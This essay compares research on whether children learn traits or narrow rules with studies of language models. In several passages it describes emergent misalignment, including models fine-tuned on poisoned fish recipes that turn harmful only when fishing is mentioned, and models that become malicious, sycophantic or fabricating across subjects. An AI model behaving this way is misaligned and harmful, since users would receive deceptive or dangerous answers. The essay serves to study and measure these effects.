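# Measuring whether an agent learned a trait or a narrow rule, in children and in models

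## What separates a learned trait from a learned narrow rule?

A trait is a lasting general disposition, such as honesty, that shapes behaviour in many situations that look different. A narrow rule is a learned link between a limited set of cues and a response. Training can produce either, and the trained behaviour looks the same in both cases. Developmental psychologists have worked for decades on how to tell them apart in children. AI researchers took up the problem more recently, when they found that training language models, the programs behind chatbots, on one subject sometimes changes their behaviour far outside it.

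Suppose a teacher praises a six-year-old girl whenever she lends a pencil to the boy at her table, and after two weeks the girl lends pencils readily. She may have come to care whether other children have what they need. She may instead have learned that she should give people what they ask for, or only that lending pencils to this boy pleases this teacher. Any of these would have produced the same behavior over those two weeks. The same problem arises when a language model gives harmful medical answers after engineers train it on several thousand medical questions, each paired with a harmful answer. The model may have learned to answer medical questions wrongly, to answer everything wrongly, or to play a character who means people harm. The training examples fit each of these equally well.

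More evidence of the same kind does not help distinguish a trait from a narrow rule. McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) borrows an example from Wittgenstein in which a man told to keep adding 2 writes the series correctly up to 1000 and then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was compatible with his having understood the instruction, and also with his having understood something else. McDowell goes further and doubts that grasping a rule is an inner mechanism at all, but an experimenter need not share that doubt to apply the example. Seeing a child lend pencils a thousand times cannot show whether the child learned a trait or a narrow rule if both predict the lending. A test has to use situations in which the two predict different behavior.

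### Breadth and flexibility

The hypotheses differ in breadth and flexibility. Breadth is how widely the behaviour spreads to new objects, new people and other kinds of acts. Flexibility is whether the behaviour changes when the usual act would defeat its purpose. The two are easy to confuse. In *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, Alston makes a related complaint about psychologists' debate over traits. He argues that critics attacked the breadth of traits, which obscured a more basic question about what type of thing a trait is.

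A narrow rule is neither broad nor flexible. The girl's might be "lend pencils to the boy at my table when the teacher is near". A rule such as "give people whatever they ask for" is much broader but just as rigid. A trait is both broad and flexible, because the learner has acquired a concern that the usual act normally serves. McDowell argues that someone with a simple propensity to be gentle with people's feelings is not yet kind, since sometimes the right thing to do will upset somebody. Honesty works the same way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), where an honest person need not be tactless and does not tell every truth merely because it is true.

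A gated disposition is a broad disposition that shows only when a particular cue is present, so from outside it can look like a narrow rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a similar pattern that the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues recorded at a children's summer camp. Each child had a set of "if… then…" links, and might, for example, become aggressive when a peer teased him but not when an adult warned him. People usually expect more consistency than this before they say someone has a trait. *Moral character* gives the example of a girl who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers, and whom few people would call honest.

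In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model matched versions of open-ended questions. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The bad behaviour went beyond anything in the recipes, so the model had learned a broad trait with a narrow trigger. A tester who never mentioned the sea would have missed it, and so, probably, would one who mentioned the sea only once.

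### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the praise always came for pencils, with the boy at the table and the teacher close by. Each test below changes one of these features and keeps the others the same. "More" means more than a similar child whom nobody praised, because many six-year-olds will comfort a crying classmate anyway.

| Test | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Trait | Gated disposition |
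|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object: the boy needs a ruler | **No change** | Shares more | Shares more | Shares more |
| New recipient: a girl from another class needs a pencil | **No change** | Shares more | Shares more | Shares more |
| No adult watching | **No change** | Shares more | Shares more | **No change** |
| Sharing would do harm: the boy wants the pencil to jab someone | **Hands it over** | **Hands it over** | Keeps it | Keeps it |
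| Related act: the boy is crying | **No change** | **No change** | Comforts more | Comforts more |

Bold marks the cells that differ from the trait's prediction in the same row, and so can distinguish another hypothesis from the trait. The tests with a new object and a new recipient are the easiest to run but the least informative, since they rule out only the narrow rule. Testing more new objects will not separate a trait from a broad rule. In principle, the test without an adult and the test with the jabbing boy are together enough to separate all four hypotheses.

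The distinction is harder to draw in real children. Keeping the pencil from the boy suggests that the girl cares only if she would have lent it for drawing; otherwise she may simply be reluctant to share. If she hands it over, she may still care but not foresee the jab. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children often harm those they mean to benefit because they understand too little about what helps and what hurts. A shy child may also care about someone but not comfort them. Alston points out that a person can have a strong need for close relationships and rarely act on it for fear of rejection.

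The last column also allows a rival explanation, that the child wants only the teacher's praise. While the teacher watches, such a child would share more, comfort more and keep the pencil from the child who jabs, then stop when the teacher leaves. A child who really cares about others, but only in the teacher's presence, would produce the same results. For McDowell the difference is decisive, because an act does not show kindness if the agent needed an outside incentive, such as a good reputation. To tell these two children apart, an experimenter needs a case in which the teacher would praise something that does the boy no good, such as tidying away a drawing he has not finished.

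The rows apply to the model with little change, with a question about investments replacing the ruler. To test flexibility, a user could tell the model that he will do the opposite of whatever it advises. A model with the rule "answer wrongly" gives him bad advice and so helps him, while a model playing a character bent on harm would give him good advice to harm him. The comparison with an untrained learner also matters for models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper, warns that a safety score for the trained model alone does not separate behaviour the model already had, spread within the trained subject, and real spread beyond it. The benchmark therefore measures the change from the original model and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

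### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes some text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first set the weights by training the network on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to reply as a helpful assistant.

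Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Training on examples repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answers slightly more probable. With rewards, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Neither method specifies the reason for an answer or the range of subjects the training should affect. Because the same weights process every input, an adjustment made on a medical question can change what the model writes about money or history. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on bad advice but not after training on matching good advice. According to *Not All Misalignment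 Is Alike*, the reason such narrow data has such broad effects remains contested.

One proposed explanation is that many of a language model's behaviours come from its persona, the character it presents. A network that has learned from all sorts of writers can continue a text in the manner of a careful doctor or a swindler, and assistant training makes one character the default. If training on harmful medical answers makes a malicious character more probable, that change alone would produce harmful answers on other subjects too. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can also acquire "conditional personas", which appear only when some cue is present.

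The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, change with each input. At each stage of the computation, every piece of text has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They can look for a direction in this space along which, say, flattering answers differ from candid ones. They can also add that direction to the activations and watch how the behaviour changes, which is called steering. Activations carry information that the trained answers alone do not. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They describe the spread of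 misalignment as broad yet uneven, and their result links some of that unevenness to the state of the model before the fine-tuning.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) means different in kind from the training examples, for instance in topic, format or pressure. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that how far a test is from the training examples, and in which direction, matters more than any sharp line between in and out. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks. A familiar fork seen from an angle held back during training is barely new, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is very new. If all the training forks had three to five tines, a six-tined fork is new only in its number of tines, but that is the difference that matters. The essay also observes that a network always generalises correctly by its own internal standard and fails only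 by the standard of the people who trained it. In the classroom, a ruler is close to a pencil and a crying boy is further away. A harmful request for a pencil closely resembles the training situation, yet it distinguishes a learned trait from a narrow rule better than the ruler does.

### Three readings of "trait"

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a trait is, so they also disagree about what a test for one would have to show. None of the interpretations below requires a claim about inner experience. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes this point explicitly for models, which it says can be measurably suggestible without holding beliefs.

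On the most modest reading, a trait is a summary of behaviour. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) take "Mary is arrogant" to mean that she performed many arrogant acts over some period, relative to a norm. The acts can look very different from one another. Dominant acts, for example, range from forbidding someone to leave the room to walking ahead of everybody else. The trait word doesn't explain the acts, just as "brittle" doesn't explain why a glass shattered (its molecular structure does). A test based on this reading needs to record many acts of many kinds over time and compare them with what others do. It also needs to distinguish stability from consistency, in the philosopher John Doris's terms. A narrow rule reliably produces stability, which is acting the same way when a similar situation recurs. Consistency is acting in line with the trait across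 different situations.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, gathered this kind of bulk evidence for 80 language models working on multi-step tasks. From 27,803 recorded runs they measured 318 features of conduct and wording, and kept the 79 that repeated within a task, stayed consistent across tasks and differed between models. For consistency across tasks, they required an average correlation of only 0.3. At that low threshold, a model's standing on one task accounts for about 9% of the variation on another, so a feature can qualify as trait-like and still be a poor guide to the next task. Tallies also fail to separate a courteous child from one drilled separately in forty courtesies, because both score equally high.

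Many researchers want more than a tally and take a trait to be a latent cause, something unobserved that produces the various acts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the idea an exact form, though for beliefs and not for traits. The model has a hidden degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, and each of its actions *a* depends on *z* and otherwise only on chance:

P(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ | *z*) = P(*a*₁ | *z*) × … × P(*a*ₖ | *z*)

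Once *z* is known, one action gives no further information about another. If *z* is generosity rather than belief, children who share more should also comfort more, but among equally generous children, sharing and comforting should be unrelated. If they are still related, something else, such as a wish for praise, connects them. The paper also restricts how *z* may translate into each action, because otherwise *z* would do little to help predict or interpret behaviour. Training allows a more direct check than correlation does. If praising the girl for lending pencils made her more generous, she should also comfort others more.

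Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, apply this reading to fine-tuning. They trained models to answer questions from a single field, such as health, in a malicious, sycophantic or fabricating character, and the models showed the same character in other fields, such as car maintenance. They call the inner disposition "character" and its visible part "persona". The spread fits a latent cause, but a broad rule like "agree with whatever the user believes" would also make a model sycophantic in both fields, and advice about health is not very different from advice about cars.

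People who accept that traits are latent causes still disagree about what those causes are. A trait might be just a cluster of narrower dispositions to form particular beliefs and desires, or it might be what explains those dispositions. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* points out that this affects how one builds a test. A researcher who holds the cluster view can collect narrow dispositions and add them up. One who rejects it has to define the trait first and work out which beliefs, desires and acts it should produce, but can tolerate more variation between situations.

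On the most demanding view, a trait is a sensitivity to reasons. McDowell's kind person helps because she sees that the situation calls for it. *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) used this view to argue that experiments that had seemed to debunk character tested stereotyped behaviours cut off from how people reason. For artificial systems, Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, asks that a value-like disposition hold across surface variation, persist without immediate approval and fit with the system's other commitments. Zare also separates an agent's way of acting from its reading of the situation. Two agents with identical dispositions can behave differently because one has misread the situation, so a tester who sees a rigid response should check whether the learner understood it.

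In its full form, this standard is too strict to be useful here. McDowell holds that nobody fully possesses one virtue without possessing all of them, a test that every six-year-old and most adults would fail. A weaker version requires only that behaviour follow the reason when the reason calls for something other than the usual act, and an experiment can set up such cases.

Whether the broad rule counts as a trait depends on the reading. A child who gives people whatever they ask for has a trait on the summary reading, and arguably on the latent-cause reading too, since one hidden cause produces many acts. She lacks a trait only on the reason-sensitive reading, which is also the only one that makes the case of the jabbing boy necessary. Two researchers can therefore agree about everything a child or a model did and still disagree about whether it learned a trait.

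## Are children's good acts consistent across situations?

A transfer test checks whether something learned in one situation changes behaviour in a different one. It can find a general trait only if children are capable of having one. If children who are honest in class were no more likely than their classmates to be honest at home or in a race, honesty in class would look like a narrow rule, and a teacher who strengthened it could hardly expect it to spread to other situations. So a sensible first question is how consistent ordinary children are.

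Researchers usually give the same children two tests and compute the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means a child's standing on one test perfectly predicts their standing on the other, and 0 means it doesn't predict it at all.

### The Character Education Inquiry

The first very large attempt to answer this question was the Character Education Inquiry, run at Teachers College, Columbia University, by Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist. They published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. According to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the Inquiry, 10,865 pupils took part in the main studies of deceit and spent an average of four hours each on the tests.

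Hartshorne and May wanted situations in which children could cheat without suspecting that anyone would know. In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions, and the staff collected the papers and secretly recorded the answers. At a later session, the pupils marked their own papers unsupervised with an answer key, and the staff could then find altered answers by checking the papers against the record. In another test, children tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of solving one of these puzzles three times in a row without looking was 1 in 4,096, so a child who did so had almost certainly peeked. Children could also cheat in athletic contests, at party games and on work they did at home.

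To test for stealing, the staff gave each child a box of puzzles that also held a dime, which seemed to belong to another puzzle. They numbered the boxes so they could tell who had kept the money. To test for lying, they asked children whether they had cheated, and asked questions about good and bad conduct that a child might answer falsely to win approval.

Scores on different kinds of test correlated weakly, at roughly 0.2 on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a child who is more honest than the median on one test has about a 56% chance of being above the median on another, compared with 50% by chance. In Doris's terms, the children showed stability without much consistency, because they were far more predictable when the situation barely changed. Those who copied from an answer key once were likely to do it again on a similar test months later.

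Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. Under their "doctrine of specificity", a child's conduct depends more on the circumstances than on "any mysterious entity residing within the child", though what the child has learned in similar situations also matters. May told a conference of educators in 1928 that habits transfer only between situations that share elements, so schools could not assume that training in one place would carry over to another.

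The correlations do not fully support May's claim, because they describe differences between children, whereas his claim was about the effects of training. If a year of good teaching made every child more honest by the same amount everywhere, the training would have transferred completely, but the correlations would not have changed. Only an experiment could test the claim, and Fairchild notes that Hartshorne and May acknowledged they had run no conclusive ones.

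The tests also differed in several ways at once. Changing an answer and pocketing a dime bring different gains, hurt different people and carry different risks of getting caught, so a weak correlation between them cannot show which difference mattered. Some of the correlation may also have had nothing to do with honesty. The Inquiry found that more intelligent children deceived less, and a pupil who already knows the answers has little reason to cheat on any classroom test.

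### Is there a common factor?

A correlation of 0.2 is low but it is not zero, and other psychologists soon asked whether one weak general disposition could account for it. Maller (1934), in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, applied a check that the statistician Charles Spearman had devised for intelligence tests. Take any four tests and write *r*₁₂ for the correlation between the first and the second. If a single hidden cause is all that connects the tests, then apart from sampling error

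*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄

because each correlation is just the product of how strongly its two tests reflect that cause. This is the latent-cause reading of a trait in a form that someone can check with a pencil. Maller reported a factor common to the Inquiry's tests of honesty, service to others, self-control and persistence.

In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty data, keeping only the tests that gave fairly repeatable scores. The single weighted combination of tests that best captured the variation among the children accounted for roughly 40% of it. Burton concluded that children have some general tendency to be honest when tempted, but he agreed with Hartshorne and May that character is not all or nothing.

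Burton's reanalysis changed the interpretation more than the numbers. Its 40% indicates only slightly more consistency than a correlation of 0.2, though it sounds like much more. When *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, their best combination captures (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. For six tests, that share is 17% if they are unrelated, 33% if they correlate at 0.2, and 40% if they correlate at 0.28.

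None of these figures shows how the consistency is spread among the children. If a quarter of them never cheated, and each of the others had a one-half chance of cheating on any given test, independently of the other tests, then two tests would correlate at 0.2. A class in which every child had a weak general tendency to be honest could produce the same average correlation, but the two classes would be very different evidence about whether a trait of honesty is possible at all.

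### Mischel's challenge and Epstein's reply

Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* showed that the problem of weak correlations extended well beyond honesty. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 that psychologists kept finding when they used questionnaires to predict behaviour. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, summarises his view that behaviour is too inconsistent for global traits to characterise individuals accurately. Decades later, Mischel wrote that researchers since Hartshorne and May had been "looking in the wrong places" because they expected people to keep roughly the same rank order in every situation. As an alternative, he proposed the "if… then…" patterns from the summer camp.

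Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are unreliable measures. Whether a child keeps a dime depends partly on his honesty, but also on whether he noticed the coin and whether a neighbour was watching. One act is like one exam question, and we wouldn't expect two single questions to rank a class in the same order. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) reports that Epstein showed, for several kinds of response, that averaging over more occasions increases reliability.

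The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If single tests correlate with one another at *r*, the average of *k* tests has a reliability of

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where reliability means the correlation one would expect with the average of another *k* tests of the same sort. To see why it works, split the variation in each test into a part that all the tests share, of size *r*, and a part peculiar to that test, of size 1 − *r*. When one adds up *k* tests, the shared parts reinforce one another and their variance grows with *k*². The peculiar parts partly cancel and their variance grows only with *k*. With ten tests that correlate at 0.2, the shared variance is 100 × 0.2 = 20 and the peculiar variance is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The reliability is therefore 20/28, or about 0.71.

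By the same reasoning, the correlation between an average and a single new test is the square root of *r* × *r*ₖ. It rises much more slowly than *r*ₖ as the average includes more tests.

| Tests in the average | Correlation with another such average | Correlation with one new test | Chance that a child above the median on the average is above it on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |
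| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last column again assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Even with an unlimited number of tests, the correlation with one new test would be at most 0.45, and the chance in the last column would be at most 65%.

Epstein's reply therefore holds for predictions of average behavior. In the Inquiry's own data on service to others, any two tests correlated at about 0.2, but the combined score on five of them correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates. A school that watches its pupils often enough can predict which ones will be helpful over a whole year, but it still cannot say with much confidence whether a particular pupil will return a dime on a particular occasion.

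The formula also makes it hard to tell a trait from a narrow rule, because it combines two things in the part of the score specific to each test. One is noise, such as whether the child happened to be tired. The other is what the child has learned about that kind of situation, for instance that copying is normal in arithmetic lessons. Averaging over many situations removes both, including the learning that makes up a narrow rule. A reliable average also doesn't show whether the shared part is a trait, because scores would also correlate if some parents drilled their children in more separate rules, like the forty courtesies, than others did.

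Researchers can separate noise from specific learning by repeating each test to estimate its reliability. The observed correlation between two tests equals the correlation between perfectly repeatable versions of them, multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.2. If each has a reliability of 0.4, perfect versions would correlate at 0.5, and noise would explain much of the inconsistency, as Epstein argued. If each has a reliability of 0.8, perfect versions would correlate at only 0.25, which means the children do behave differently in the two situations.

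This kind of evidence mostly suggests that behaviour really is specific to situations. Burton had already dropped the less reliable tests, and those he kept still correlated modestly. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake reported observing college students' conscientiousness repeatedly in each of many situations, such as getting to class on time or keeping notes in order. Averaging over occasions made students' behaviour within a situation look very stable, but the average correlation between situations stayed at about 0.13. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* also distinguishes stability over time from consistency between situations, since averaging over occasions can be used to study either, and a gain in the first does not guarantee a gain in the second.

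### Helping, comforting and sharing

Researchers have since looked for consistency in much younger children, and in kindness instead of honesty. For *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (2023), Paz, Davidov and colleagues visited 151 Israeli children at home at 18 and 36 months, and saw 138 of them at both ages. Each visit gave the child five chances to do something for an adult. Two called for practical help, such as handing back a pen the experimenter had dropped or finding a ball she pretended not to see. Two called for comfort. In one, the child's mother pretended to hurt her finger. In the other, the experimenter cried over a bumped knee or, at the later visit, looked sad about a broken doll. The fifth called for sharing. The experimenter emptied a bag of snacks into the child's bowl and looked sadly at her own empty one.

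The correlations between types of kindness were about as weak as the Inquiry's:

| Pair of behaviours | At 18 months | At 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Helping and comforting | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Comforting and amount shared | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Helping and amount shared | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The figures in the bottom row are indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The scores for helping and comforting each combine only two tasks, so noise must have weakened the correlations somewhat. But the design could also have raised them, because a child who felt sociable that day or liked the experimenter might have done more for her in every task.

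Paz and colleagues also found correlations between children's behaviour at 18 months and at 36 months, which mood on the day cannot explain. The correlation between the two ages was 0.24 for comforting, 0.23 for the amount shared and 0.15 for practical help. Toddlers who comforted more at 18 months also tended to share more at 36 months (0.23). Paz and colleagues describe the correlations over time between different types of kind act as similar in size to those within a type, and take the results as evidence of a moderately stable disposition towards kindness.

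Their full set of correlations is less uniform than that. The four that compare a measure with itself average 0.21, while the ten that compare different types of kindness average 0.09, and sharing at 18 months was unrelated to comforting at 36 months (−0.05). By their own reasoning, stronger links within types than between them would suggest separate dispositions. Their statistical model, which tries to remove the noise in individual tasks, gives more support to a general disposition. Early helping and comforting predicted later sharing (coefficient 0.30) about as well as they predicted later helping and comforting (0.32), though only the link to later sharing was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

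A model with a single factor for all kindness fitted the data poorly at both ages. A model with two factors, one for helping and comforting and one for sharing, fitted well, and the two factors had a correlation of about 0.3. Sharing may form a separate factor because the child has to give something up. However, both sharing scores came from the same snack, so differences in children's appetite that day could also have produced the separate factor.

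Paz and colleagues cite four earlier studies that found no links between types of kindness in young children and four that found modest ones. A weak but real link would produce roughly this mix in small samples, since a study of 50 children would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about seven times in ten. Twin studies give more support to a general disposition. When researchers observed twins aged three and a half, those who shared more also tended to comfort others more, and the same genetic influences explained much of the overlap. Among seven-year-old twins, researchers found a general factor behind five facets of kindness, along with genetic influences specific to each facet. But this second result relies on mothers' reports, and a mother who thinks of her daughter as kind may rate her highly on all five.

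The snack task also showed which children shared unprompted and which waited for a cue. The experimenter first looked sad, then hinted without words, and finally asked for some of the snack. At 36 months, 63% of the children who shared did so only after she asked. A child who had learned only the narrow rule "share when an adult asks" would wait for the request, but so might a caring child who could not work out what the experimenter wanted.

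The follow-up helps a little in choosing between these explanations. At 36 months, 6 of the 19 toddlers who had responded to the wordless hint at 18 months shared unprompted, compared with none of the 19 who had shared only on request. This suggests that those 6 had needed the hint only to understand the situation. Children who shared without a cue also gave more of their snack, with correlations of 0.31 at the first visit and 0.36 at the second, which a difference in understanding alone would not explain. The groups are tiny, however, and sharing unprompted was only partly consistent with other unprompted kindness. At 36 months, children who shared spontaneously were more likely to try to mend the doll before the experimenter showed them how, but no more likely to start picking up dropped crayons before she did.

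## Do labels and rewards for one act change what children do on another task?

Only an experiment can show whether changing a child's behaviour on one task also changes it on another. The experimenter gets children to do something generous, says different things about it to different children, and then watches what they do on a new task.

The experimenter must first get nearly every child to perform the act, usually by asking or by having an adult do it first. Otherwise only the children who share unprompted would hear the praise, and they may have been kinder from the start. The experimenter then randomly assigns the children to hear different remarks, with one group hearing none, and measures the original act again along with at least one different act, ideally both immediately and some weeks later. Repeating the original act shows whether the remark had any effect, the different act shows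 whether that effect extends beyond the original act, and the later measurement shows how long it lasts.

Even a large change in a child's general disposition would be hard to detect with one new task. Suppose any two kind acts correlate at 0.2, as in the Character Education Inquiry, and only because both reflect a shared disposition. Suppose a remark then raises that disposition by one standard deviation, which would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 84th percentile. The score on one new task rises by only √0.2, or about 0.45, standard deviations, because most of the score depends on other things. The average score on *k* tasks rises by √*r*ₖ standard deviations, where *r*ₖ is its reliability from the Spearman-Brown formula. For four tasks, the rise is 0.71. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, an experimenter would need about 80 children in each group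 with one new task, or about 32 with four.

### Rewards that lasted without spreading

In an experiment that J. Philippe Rushton and Goody Teachman reported in 1978, 60 boys aged 8 to 11 watched an adult give away some winnings from a game. The experimenter then rewarded or punished the boys when they did the same. Reward and punishment both still affected the boys' giving two weeks later, but the effects did not carry over to a different task. The boys seem to have learned something about giving in that game, which fits May's claim that habits transfer only between situations that share elements.

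The lack of transfer is weaker evidence than the lasting effect. Even if the experimenters had split the 60 boys into just two equal groups, they would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a one-standard-deviation change in disposition on a single new task. The comparison between tasks is more informative. If the rewards had changed only a general disposition, and both tasks reflected it equally well, the boys' behavior should have changed to a similar degree on both. A clear effect on one task and none detected on the other suggests that at least part of what the boys learned was specific to the game.

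It is also unclear why the effect lasted two weeks. Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that children may repeat a praised act simply to keep an adult's approval, and that this motive may fade once the adult is gone. They therefore favour measures taken later, somewhere else, and with no obvious reward on offer. A delay alone is not enough, because a boy who returns to the same game may expect the same approval.

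Evidence on everyday praise is also inconclusive. Henderlong and Lepper cite a 1991 study by Joan Grusec in which mothers who praised their four-year-olds more for kind acts had children who behaved less kindly. Praise may have discouraged the children, but mothers of less helpful children may also praise them more when they do help.

### Praising the act or praising the child

In *Attribution, Reinforcement, and Altruism* (1980), Grusec and Erica Redler compared praise for an act with a dispositional attribution, which means telling someone that an act shows what kind of person they are. According to the psychologist Adam Grant, children aged seven and eight won marbles and donated some to poor children, and the experimenter remarked that they had shared quite a bit. Some of the children then heard that giving the marbles was good, and "a nice and helpful thing to do". Others heard that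 they were probably the kind of person who enjoys helping people "whenever you can", and that they were very nice and helpful. A control group received neither kind of praise.

Children who received either kind of praise later donated more than children who received none. But when they had new chances to give and share a couple of weeks later, those who had heard about their character were much more generous than those who had heard about their act. A single remark about character seemed to have an effect that both lasted and generalized, whereas Rushton and Teachman had found an effect that lasted but did not generalize.

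The result depended on age. Grant reports that praise for character had no lasting benefit among five-year-olds, and that praise for the act worked as well as praise for character among ten-year-olds. Five-year-olds may be too young to make moral character part of a stable sense of self, which children are just forming at about eight. Ten-year-olds may no longer need the label because they can infer what kind of person they are from their own generous acts.

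Other research supports only part of this explanation. Chen, Corriveau and Harris (2017) found that by age four, children can use a trait label to predict what a stranger will do, but find it much harder to infer a trait from past acts and then predict from that. In *Children's use of dispositional attributions in predicting the performance and behavior* (Stipek and Daniels, 1990), kindergartners, the youngest children in the study, expected a classmate with a good label to do better at everything, even things unrelated to the label. If five-year-olds thought about themselves in this way, a label should affect a wider range of their behavior at five than at eight.

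Stipek and Daniels also found that older children expected their classmates to change less over a year. That suggests a more precise version of the explanation, in which a label affects what five-year-olds do on many tasks, but only briefly. An experimenter could test this by giving five-year-olds several tasks within minutes of the label and again two weeks later. A good test would need many children, because showing that the effect differs between two ages takes about four times as many as showing it at one age, even if the difference is as large as the effect itself.

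In *Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Consequences of Praising Altruism*, Mills and Grusec (1989) compared dispositional praise, other praise and no praise among eight- and nine-year-olds. Only dispositional praise improved the children's sharing and their view of themselves. This supports the earlier finding about labels at roughly the same age, but fits less well with the earlier finding that praise for the act also increased donations.

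The praise could have separately improved the children's self-image and increased their sharing, so the better self-image may not have caused the sharing. To test whether it did, an experimenter would need to change children's self-image by some means other than an adult's praise and see whether their sharing changed too.

### A confound in the wording

Grusec and Redler's two remarks differ in more than whether they concern the act or the child. The praise for the act mentioned marbles and poor children. The praise for character mentioned helping others "whenever you can". A child who simply took each remark as an instruction would have learned a narrow rule from one and a much broader rule from the other, and would have behaved as the experiment found. To separate the two differences, an experimenter needs all four of these remarks:

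| | About the act | About the child |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | It was good to give marbles to those children | You are someone who gives marbles to poor children |
| Broad | It is good to help people whenever you can | You are someone who helps people whenever you can |

Grusec and Redler compared, roughly, the narrow remark about the act with the broad remark about the child. If breadth causes transfer, the two broad remarks should produce equal transfer. If the reference to character causes it, even the narrow remark about the child should make children more generous on tasks without marbles.

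Their dispositional remark also combined a label with praise. Henderlong and Lepper distinguish the two because telling a child she seems like the kind of person who helps conveys approval only indirectly, whereas telling her she is very nice conveys it openly. A group that heard only the label, in a neutral tone, would show whether the compliment mattered.

### "Helping" and "being a helper"

An experiment with younger children comes closer to holding breadth constant. Bryan, Master and Walton (2014), in *"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"*, tested 149 children aged three to six. An adult first talked to each child about helping, using either a verb (saying, for example, that some children choose to help) or a noun (that some children choose to be helpers). Neither version limits helping to a particular object or person, so the noun does not state a broader rule than the verb.

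The child then started playing with toys, and the adult gave the child four chances to stop and help, by picking up a mess, opening a container, putting toys away and gathering spilled crayons. Children who had heard the noun helped significantly more than those who had heard the verb. According to UC San Diego's *Want a Young Child to "Help" or "Be a Helper"?*, children who heard the verb helped no more than children who had heard nothing about helping.

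In the second experiment, a new adult gave the children chances to help, and the noun still had an effect. This makes it less likely that the children were only trying to please the person who had talked about helpers. They may still have wanted to please adults in general, and a three-year-old may assume that both experimenters want the same thing.

The finding about the verb is less certain than the finding about the noun. With two experiments and two wordings in each, there were at most about 37 children per group, and fewer if there was also a baseline group. Groups of 37 give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Talking about "helping" could therefore have had a smaller effect that went undetected.

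Bryan had earlier reported similar effects in adults, who voted more when researchers spoke of being a voter and cheated less when asked not to be a cheater. But in 2016 the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues reported a large field experiment in which the noun "voter" did not raise turnout. Bryan and his collaborators objected that the elections were too minor to engage anyone's sense of identity. The dispute concerns adults and a different act, but it is a reason to be cautious about how reliably one noun changes behaviour.

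The helper experiments also test less than Grusec and Redler's did. The children heard about helpers before they had done anything, so nobody was drawing a conclusion about them from something they did. The chances to help came shortly afterwards, and all four were small practical jobs for an adult. These jobs are more alike than sharing and comforting, which Paz and colleagues found to be only weakly related in toddlers. A child who had learned only to do small jobs for adults would have done well on all four.

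### When the helper spills the milk

Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues (2020), in *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks*, studied how 139 children aged four and five responded when their attempts to help failed. In the first study, they asked each child either "to help" or to "be a helper", then had the child act out scenes of success and failure, such as pouring milk or pretending to spill it. After the failures, children asked to "be a helper" had more negative attitudes than those asked "to help".

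The second study measured actual helping. According to Education Week (2018), children who had heard the verb were as likely to help again after a mishap, even when helping was difficult or did not benefit them. Those who had heard the noun helped again only when it was easy and in their own interest, and they gave lower ratings of their own ability to help.

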